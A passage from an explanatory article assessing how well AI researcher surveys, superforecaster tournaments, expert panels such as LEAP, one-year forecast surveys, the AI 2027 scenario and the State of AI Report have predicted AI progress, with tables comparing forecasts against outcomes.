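| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. It should have been no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that outperform people at every task can also do every occupation.

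The 2016 probabilities show the gap even more clearly. The median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task within 20 years, but a 0.01% chance of doing every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ, but the questions differed in two other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering about all occupations, respondents had to forecast four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is very hard to automate may make full automation seem further away, but it may also make people think more carefully, so the later date isn't necessarily the worse forecast.

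The survey's third, indirect approach was to ask respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. At the same rate of progress, the median area would reach human-level performance 19 years after the 2023 survey. This is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. The 19-year estimate assumes constant progress, but 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had sped up.

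Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations into a single estimate, which reaches 50% probability in 2073. He also found that the 2047 date for tasks had received far more publicity than the date for occupations. Someone who has read only that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" has seen the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

### The 13-year shift

The 50% date for AI that can do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019 and contacted some of the 2016 respondents again. They also got a 50% date of 2060, with a slightly looser definition of human-level AI. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

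The change most likely happened because researchers had seen a year of rapid progress, including the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. It was too large to be a sampling accident. Adding four conferences and journals to the survey did not cause it either, since researchers who published in them gave similar answers to those from the original two.

A large revision can be reasonable when forecasters learn something important. This one also looks less erratic when measured in waiting time, because the wait for a 50% chance fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for a 10% chance from seven years to four, both drops of roughly 40%. But what researchers learned was mostly what AI could already do, and they had apparently failed to anticipate it only a year earlier. A government that had planned around 2060 would have had to redo its plans after 15 months.

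Comparing waves is still more informative than taking any one date literally, because the wording stayed almost the same and the framing effects should mostly cancel out. The 2023 wave is good evidence that researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner, but weak evidence that it will arrive around 2047. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and advises treating them as rough estimates.

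The large sample allows a precise estimate of the average opinion, but the opinions remain far apart. Adamczewski recommends quoting a range instead of a single year. In his combined estimate, the median researcher gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range leaves out much of the disagreement. For 2048, a quarter of the researchers gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

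## How did superforecasters and expert panels do?

Respondents to the large surveys received the same pay whether their forecasts were good or bad. Since 2021, several smaller projects have paid people for accuracy, and some have recruited superforecasters to work alongside experts. These projects test whether incentives and proven forecasting skill lead to better forecasts of AI.

### Steinhardt's contest

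In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company whose forecasters compete for cash prizes. The forecasters predicted what the best scores on several benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years.

One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021 the best AI system solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022, but the result was 50.3%. They had not expected AI to reach that score until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was surprisingly high. Their forecast for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to physics, was also too low, though by much less.

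The miss on MATH was so large partly because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the miss would have been much smaller. But the later forecasts would still have been too low, because the best score was about 90% in 2024.

In a 2023 follow-up, Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of that summer's MATH and MMLU scores. He ranked the Metaculus community and himself first, then the XPT's experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters last. Two benchmarks are a weak basis for a ranking, but experts also outperformed superforecasters on AI in the XPT's own later results.

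### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was much larger. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as many shorter-term developments. Hadshar describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

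Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did not converge, although the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring them together. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 9%.

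Those forecasts can't be scored yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension of long passages.

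| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These numbers are better than they look. If each one is the probability given to a result at least as good as the actual one, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% over many questions, not 100%, because results would land above the forecaster's median as often as below it.

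With only four questions, the average could be well below 50% by chance. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about 0.1% of the time. If one shared cause determined all four results, those chances would be 25% and 10%. The actual chances are somewhere in between, so bad luck could plausibly explain the experts' results but is a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters'.

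### Why the two groups came out level

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, although the experts did better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The questions about climate technology may help explain this. Both groups expected too much progress there, and the experts expected more:

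| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On these questions, experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so the overall tie doesn't mean that the two groups are equally good at forecasting AI. Because the same optimism could explain both results, they don't show that the AI experts understood their field better than the climate experts understood theirs.

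Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical forecasts, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both mechanical forecasts do well on such questions.

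This result is easy to misapply to AI. Someone forecasting "no change" would have expected the best MATH score to stay near 50%, but it rose to about 90% within two years. The mechanical forecasts could offset such misses over a mixed set of questions because they were right about everything that stayed the same.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It seemed to do slightly better than "no change", though the evidence was weak, and it did not beat the trend. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error that most of the group shares, such as most participants' low expectations for AI benchmarks.

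In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and every long-run risk estimate it examined. Forecasters' short-run accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust low estimates of the chance of catastrophe over high ones.

That doesn't prove the two are unrelated, because luck strongly affects a person's score on 38 questions and would hide a weak relationship. But nobody can currently use the XPT record to choose between the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 9%, and the next large group of questions doesn't resolve until 2030.

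### A threshold that AI had already reached

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of whether language models could make a deliberate or accidental epidemic more likely. Experts and superforecasters estimated when AI would match specialists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and how much the risk would rise if it did. They expected AI to reach that level around 2030, but testing showed it had already done so in 2025.

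This error matters more than a missed benchmark forecast because the forecasters had tied their estimates of danger to the threshold. By their own reasoning, those who thought the threshold was five years away were underestimating the risk at the time. But a high test score doesn't prove that a model would help someone in a real laboratory, so the result is better evidence of how well the forecasters knew current AI than of the actual level of danger.

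The organisers of such a study can reduce this problem by testing the latest models just before they ask for forecasts.

### How LEAP works

The institute's current project, LEAP, is designed to produce a continuous record. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, with a survey of five or six questions roughly every month. LEAP repeats some questions each year, which shows how the same people change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's methods and first three surveys.

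By then, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twelve of them had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

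The organisers recruited experts from lists of highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, economists who study technology and staff of policy institutes. Of the roughly 4,000 people listed, 280 completed a survey. Other experts joined through recommendations.

Because so few people took part, the panel could easily be unrepresentative. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. The researchers gave underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how closely people follow new models.

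Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, plus the chance of prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top few can encourage people to make forecasts more extreme than their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule.

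LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities. For quantities, forecasters usually give three numbers: a median, a 25th percentile (they think there is a 25% chance of a lower result) and a 75th percentile. If q is the forecast for percentile τ, written as a fraction, and y is the result, the score is:

- τ(y − q) if the result is at or above the forecast
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if the result is below it

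Lower scores are better. The rule gives a large penalty when the result is far above a forecaster's 75th percentile or far below their 25th, and a smaller one when the result falls on the other side of that percentile. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting their percentiles honestly.

### Why the median can mislead

Newspapers usually quote the median forecast, which leaves out most of the uncertainty. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. The researchers also combined all the experts' probability distributions into one, and the middle half of that distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

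The researchers split this spread into two parts:

total variance = average variance of each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

The variance in the experts' forecasts comes from individual experts' uncertainty and from disagreement between experts. Each accounted for about half the variance across all questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, so about half would remain even if every expert agreed on the most likely outcome.

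Experts disagreed with one another, but computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry gave similar forecasts on average. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed they usually expected less progress. Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%.

### LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath

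Panellists in LEAP's first survey forecast the best score on the main part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The organisers told them that the record in April 2025 was 19%. Results for the later dates come from Todd, who is also a panellist.

| Date | Public median | Expert median | Experts' median 25th–75th percentiles | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 23–41% | 40% |
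| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 38–70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 52–93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The first forecast was reasonable. Under LEAP's scoring rule, where lower is better, the experts' three median answers for 2025 would score a total of 9.0. The public's median answers would score 15.3, and a forecast of no change from 19% would score 31.5.

However, part of the expected progress had happened before the experts' forecasts became public. By August 2025 a Google model had scored 29%, only two points below the experts' median forecast of 31% by December.

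The later forecasts were much worse. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 70% by the end of 2027, but AI reached 94% more than a year before that date. That score was also above the experts' 75th percentile for 2030. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of 90% or more by then.

### Fifteen programming problems

LEAP's fourth survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. It included a question on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark whose maintainers regularly replace the problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

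On this question, the experts' five-year forecast was out of date within weeks. But the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so GPT-5.2's 33% was five correct answers, and each additional answer was worth almost seven points. The best four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had together.

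A model that solves a third of such problems on average would get between two and eight right, or 13% to 53%, on about 95% of these tests. Because LEAP counts the best score, one lucky model can determine the result. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole miss, though, because a model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right only about 5% of the time, and almost never eight.

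### Work and revenue

Experts expected AI to assist with 4% of American working hours in 2025. Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%, which was within the experts' median range of 2.5% to 6%. The background information contributed to what looks like another underestimate of AI.

The organisers had told panellists that the share in September 2024 was 2%, so those who forecast 4% expected AI use to double. The 2% estimate came from an early version of a study. A later version put the share at about 4.1% in November 2024, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The experts' forecasts were too low, but if 5.7% is comparable with the revised estimate, AI use grew by only about 40%, which is less than they expected.

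AI companies' revenue also rose faster than panellists expected. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast was $225 billion for leading AI companies, and he thinks it may be too high.

The institute does not seem to have published an overall accuracy report for LEAP yet. So far, results come mainly from its comments on particular surveys and from Todd, who compared forecasts with outcomes on a few questions he chose. Those questions are mostly about fast-moving benchmarks and company growth, so they may make the panel look more pessimistic about AI than a full set would. Forecasters were closer on the wider economy. Todd notes that most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared.

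### How a superforecaster reads a question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, answered two of its questions. The first was about the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. Mayland checked the definitions and the organisers' starting figure of 0.27% for late 2024. He then looked at the growth of Waymo, the main company offering such trips, and estimated that the share would roughly double every year. Three doublings gave him 2.2% for 2027, and another three gave 17.3% for 2030.

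Before settling on those numbers, he imagined that he had been wrong and asked why. An accident might lead to stricter rules, or Tesla might suddenly convert many of its existing cars into taxis. The median expert forecast was 7% for 2027, and he thought the experts were paying too little attention to regulation and to how long it takes to expand from city to city. Other superforecasters were also cautious, with medians of 2% for 2027 and 8% for 2030.

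The second question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The answer depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute recognising the solution, which it does only after a two-year wait. A yes by the end of 2027 therefore required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland took this into account and gave a 2% chance by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%.

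According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, but that was too late for the first deadline. Unless the institute changes its rules, the 2027 question will resolve as no, giving Mayland a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 and the median expert 0.01. If a public solution had been enough, the answer would already be yes, and their scores would be 0.96 and 0.81.

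Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by 2027 "woefully off", although it will probably score well. By 2030, however, the two-year wait may be over, and Mayland's higher forecast would score better than the experts' if the institute accepts a solution and judges AI's contribution large enough.

A LEAP question about government action also nearly resolved earlier than expected. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had already released them, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concluded that the suspension did not count. A reader who saw only that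 the question was still open might think governments had not yet intervened.

### How panellists changed their minds

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. Panellists estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale proposed by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

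The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with the answers they had given to the same question in 2025. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The superforecasters shifted in the direction that the early benchmark results would suggest. But those results measured what AI can do, and a model can solve very hard mathematics problems years before it changes society as much as electricity did.

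## How did one-year forecasts, scenarios and company leaders' predictions do?

Forecasts for the end of the current year can be checked quickly. AI Digest's survey for 2025 consisted entirely of such forecasts, and its organisers had settled nearly all of them by early 2026.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, according to Epoch AI. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and few other groups expected faster progress. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

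| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
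| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | None (category dropped) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

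The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out that the median forecast before the announcement was lower than the score o3 had already achieved. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 points too low and the median after the announcement about 10 points too high. These opposite errors offset each other in the overall forecast of 40%. On Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, where 15 people answered the same question, the combined forecast was 65.7% at one point early in 2025.

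The median forecasts for the three settled questions on OpenAI's risk levels have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Most of that score comes from the 30% forecast on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Without that question, which the organisers had at first expected to resolve as ambiguous, the average would be 0.14.

The largest error was on revenue. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from an up-to-date starting figure of about $6.4 billion, so the old starting figure explains about two fifths of the error. The rest arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold that year.

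The question about public concern is the only one in the table for which predicting no change would have been more accurate than the median forecast. Respondents expected the share of worried Americans to more than quadruple, but it rose by about half.

More than a third of respondents to a typical question also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, revenue and public concern, 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome. That is good calibration overall, but the share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue.

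People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group's accuracy scores averaged −0.014 and the second group's averaged 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Higher accuracy scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

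The AI Futures Project suggested that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts put the world roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as accurately, so the results aren't evidence for 2030 over 2040. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to take decades, because they think high scores are weak evidence of how close it is.

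### The 2026 edition

The survey's organisers ran it again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work (uplift). Entries closed on 25 January 2026. The questions resolve based on where things stand at the end of December, but there is already evidence on a few of them.

One question asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single number. The record in January was 154, and it had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. In April, traders' median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* was about 174. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used 161 as the current value. At 15.5 points a year, the index would end the year at about 167, although one strong model in the autumn could have closed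 much of the gap to the traders' forecast.

On the revenue question, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion a year by July, already more than three times the 2025 figure for all three companies. Their figures are hard to add up because customers often buy AI services through a cloud provider, and the two companies count those sales differently. OpenAI counts only its own share, while Anthropic counts the full price, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* explains.

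Another question is about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. In March, the median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was just under four months. The organisers may struggle to settle the question precisely, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A further question is about whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave an 86% chance that the last YouGov poll of the year would show more people seeing mainly drawbacks than mainly benefits.

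### Turning a scenario into a speed

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story with specific dates about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The story includes many numbers so that people can check it against real events.

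The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication. A simple version of the multiplier is the time in the scenario divided by the time in reality, which here is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

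Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The writers expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what they expected.

The writers combined these results and concluded that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. That figure depends on how they weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

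An invented example shows why the difference is so large. Suppose all seven predictions about computing power have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, spread over four categories, have a multiplier of 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.73, while the average over the five categories is 0.6. The writers have a sensible reason for using categories. They are mainly unsure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much of it there will be. But they chose the weights after seeing the results.

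The writers had published a chart of how they expected METR's 80% time horizon for coding to grow, but one of its curves was wrong. Progress was at 0.66 of the expected pace when compared with that curve, which is the better test of what readers had seen. It was at 1.04 when compared with a curve that their model actually produced for the story's dates, which is the better test of the model.

The writers turn a multiplier into a date by stretching the rest of the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The writers also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and adjusting for that gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030.

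By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace, with a central estimate of 75%. They had also dropped some predictions from the list: the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, where it had mostly been on schedule. Part of the increase from 65% to 75% may therefore come from the change in the list.

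Actual revenue was well ahead of the story by then. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the story earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Other parts of the story had not happened. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign that the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects and given them priority access to computing power, as it does in the story's mid-2026.

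### How the writers' own dates moved

The *AI 2027* team also publishes forecasts with probabilities. They moved their dates later over 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Most of these forecasts are for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The table gives the dates by which two of the writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, saw a 50% chance of an automated coder.

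| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and not because a measurement required it. At one doubling every four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of his shift.

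By August the writers preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 then, an extra speed that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On those guesses, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

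The result depends heavily on the first guess, and the evidence for it is poor. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With the other two guesses unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027 and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

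The largest change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

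All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would prefer such a system to a team of the world's best human researchers, which makes it a more demanding standard than the automated coder. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. By their figures, the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a story they had judged too fast in both of that year's reviews.

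This forecast relies on an uncertain estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 times and the same share were due to AI, AI would account for an acceleration of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues checked other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these also use Anthropic's reports about itself.

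None of these forecasts can be scored yet. Kokotajlo's median date moved by about two years in eight months, so anyone who plans around such a date should expect it to move again.

### Is a scenario a fair test?

The argument for grading a scenario is that its writers have to commit to a whole picture. A forecaster who answers separate questions can rate fast progress as likely on one and slow progress as likely on another without noticing the conflict. The writers of a story with dates have to decide what revenue, hacking ability and government policy would look like at the same point in time. If most of the events then happen in roughly the order described, that is some evidence that the writers understand what drives them. Their method also gives a rule for learning from the result, which is to keep the story and change its speed.

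One objection is that the pace is easy to misread, because the writers' median dates were later than the story's. The superhuman coder in the story arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. A writer whose median was mid-2028 would have expected it after about 38 months, or at 60% of the story's pace, so a grade of 65% is close to what that writer had forecast.

The story also gives no probabilities, so nobody can apply a proper scoring rule to it. Its early chapters are the easiest to get right, and the writers admit that one long passage, about how companies train and instruct their models, was already true at publication. The most important part, in which AI automates AI research, begins in 2027. Anyone who applies a single multiplier to the whole story assumes that this part will run at the same relative speed as the earlier ones.

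Much of the text is also open to interpretation. The writers expected companies to update their models "frequently", and a reader of the February review complained that they had never said how often that was. Another prediction is that in late 2026 AI will do everything a computer science degree teaches. When someone opened a Manifold market on this, a trader asked why it wasn't already true. The market's creator decided to require an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer, which is a much more demanding claim.

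The numerical predictions in *AI 2027* are therefore a fair test of its writers' near-term expectations, if graders compare outcomes with the writers' medians as well as with the story. The rest of the scenario is better evidence of whether the writers foresaw the right kinds of events.

### The State of AI Report's predictions

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, has ended each edition since 2018 with six to ten predictions for the next 12 months. It grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded by the 2026 edition, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

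The predictions from 2025 did worse than most, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Earlier predictions did best on products and company behaviour (75%, counting partial hits as half) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each). Several misses came true later. One prediction from 2018 was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. Chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

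The authors got 48% of their predictions right, but we can't tell from this whether they are good forecasters, because they don't give probabilities. They were well calibrated if they thought each prediction had an even chance, but badly overconfident if they thought each was 80% likely.

Some of the hits were also scored generously. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every verdict. One prediction from 2021 was that a small image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the record holder's 2.44 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report counted this as a hit because a model with 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many, "almost matched" the record with 89.53%. Another prediction was that AI agents of a new type would surpass human performance in large, rich games. The report counted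 that as a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction".

The authors say they never edit a prediction after publication. But in their notes on a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips, they say the next year's edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". That prediction also counts as a hit. If these three were misses, the success rate would be 43%.

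The authors publish the reason for each verdict, so outsiders can make such corrections. Of the nine predictions open for 2027, most describe a recognisable event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule about who is liable for purchases by AI agents, but the full text of one is "AGI 2027."

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark and far too little revenue. She had forecast about $17 billion in revenue, and she put the outcome at $30.5 billion. She had also misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which was close to $17 billion. But she thinks she made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading probably made no difference.

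Someone can therefore come third out of more than 400 people and still be off by almost half on one question. A ranking only compares forecasters with each other, and nearly everyone underestimated revenue.

On 14 January Cotra registered new forecasts for 2026. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. The record was then just under five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March Cotra had written on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

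She also listed ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August she checked them on Planned Obsolescence:

- Among the easier tasks, AI had beaten a *Pokémon* game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple two-hour story game. She was unsure about the children's party, and a coherent four-minute film seemed close.
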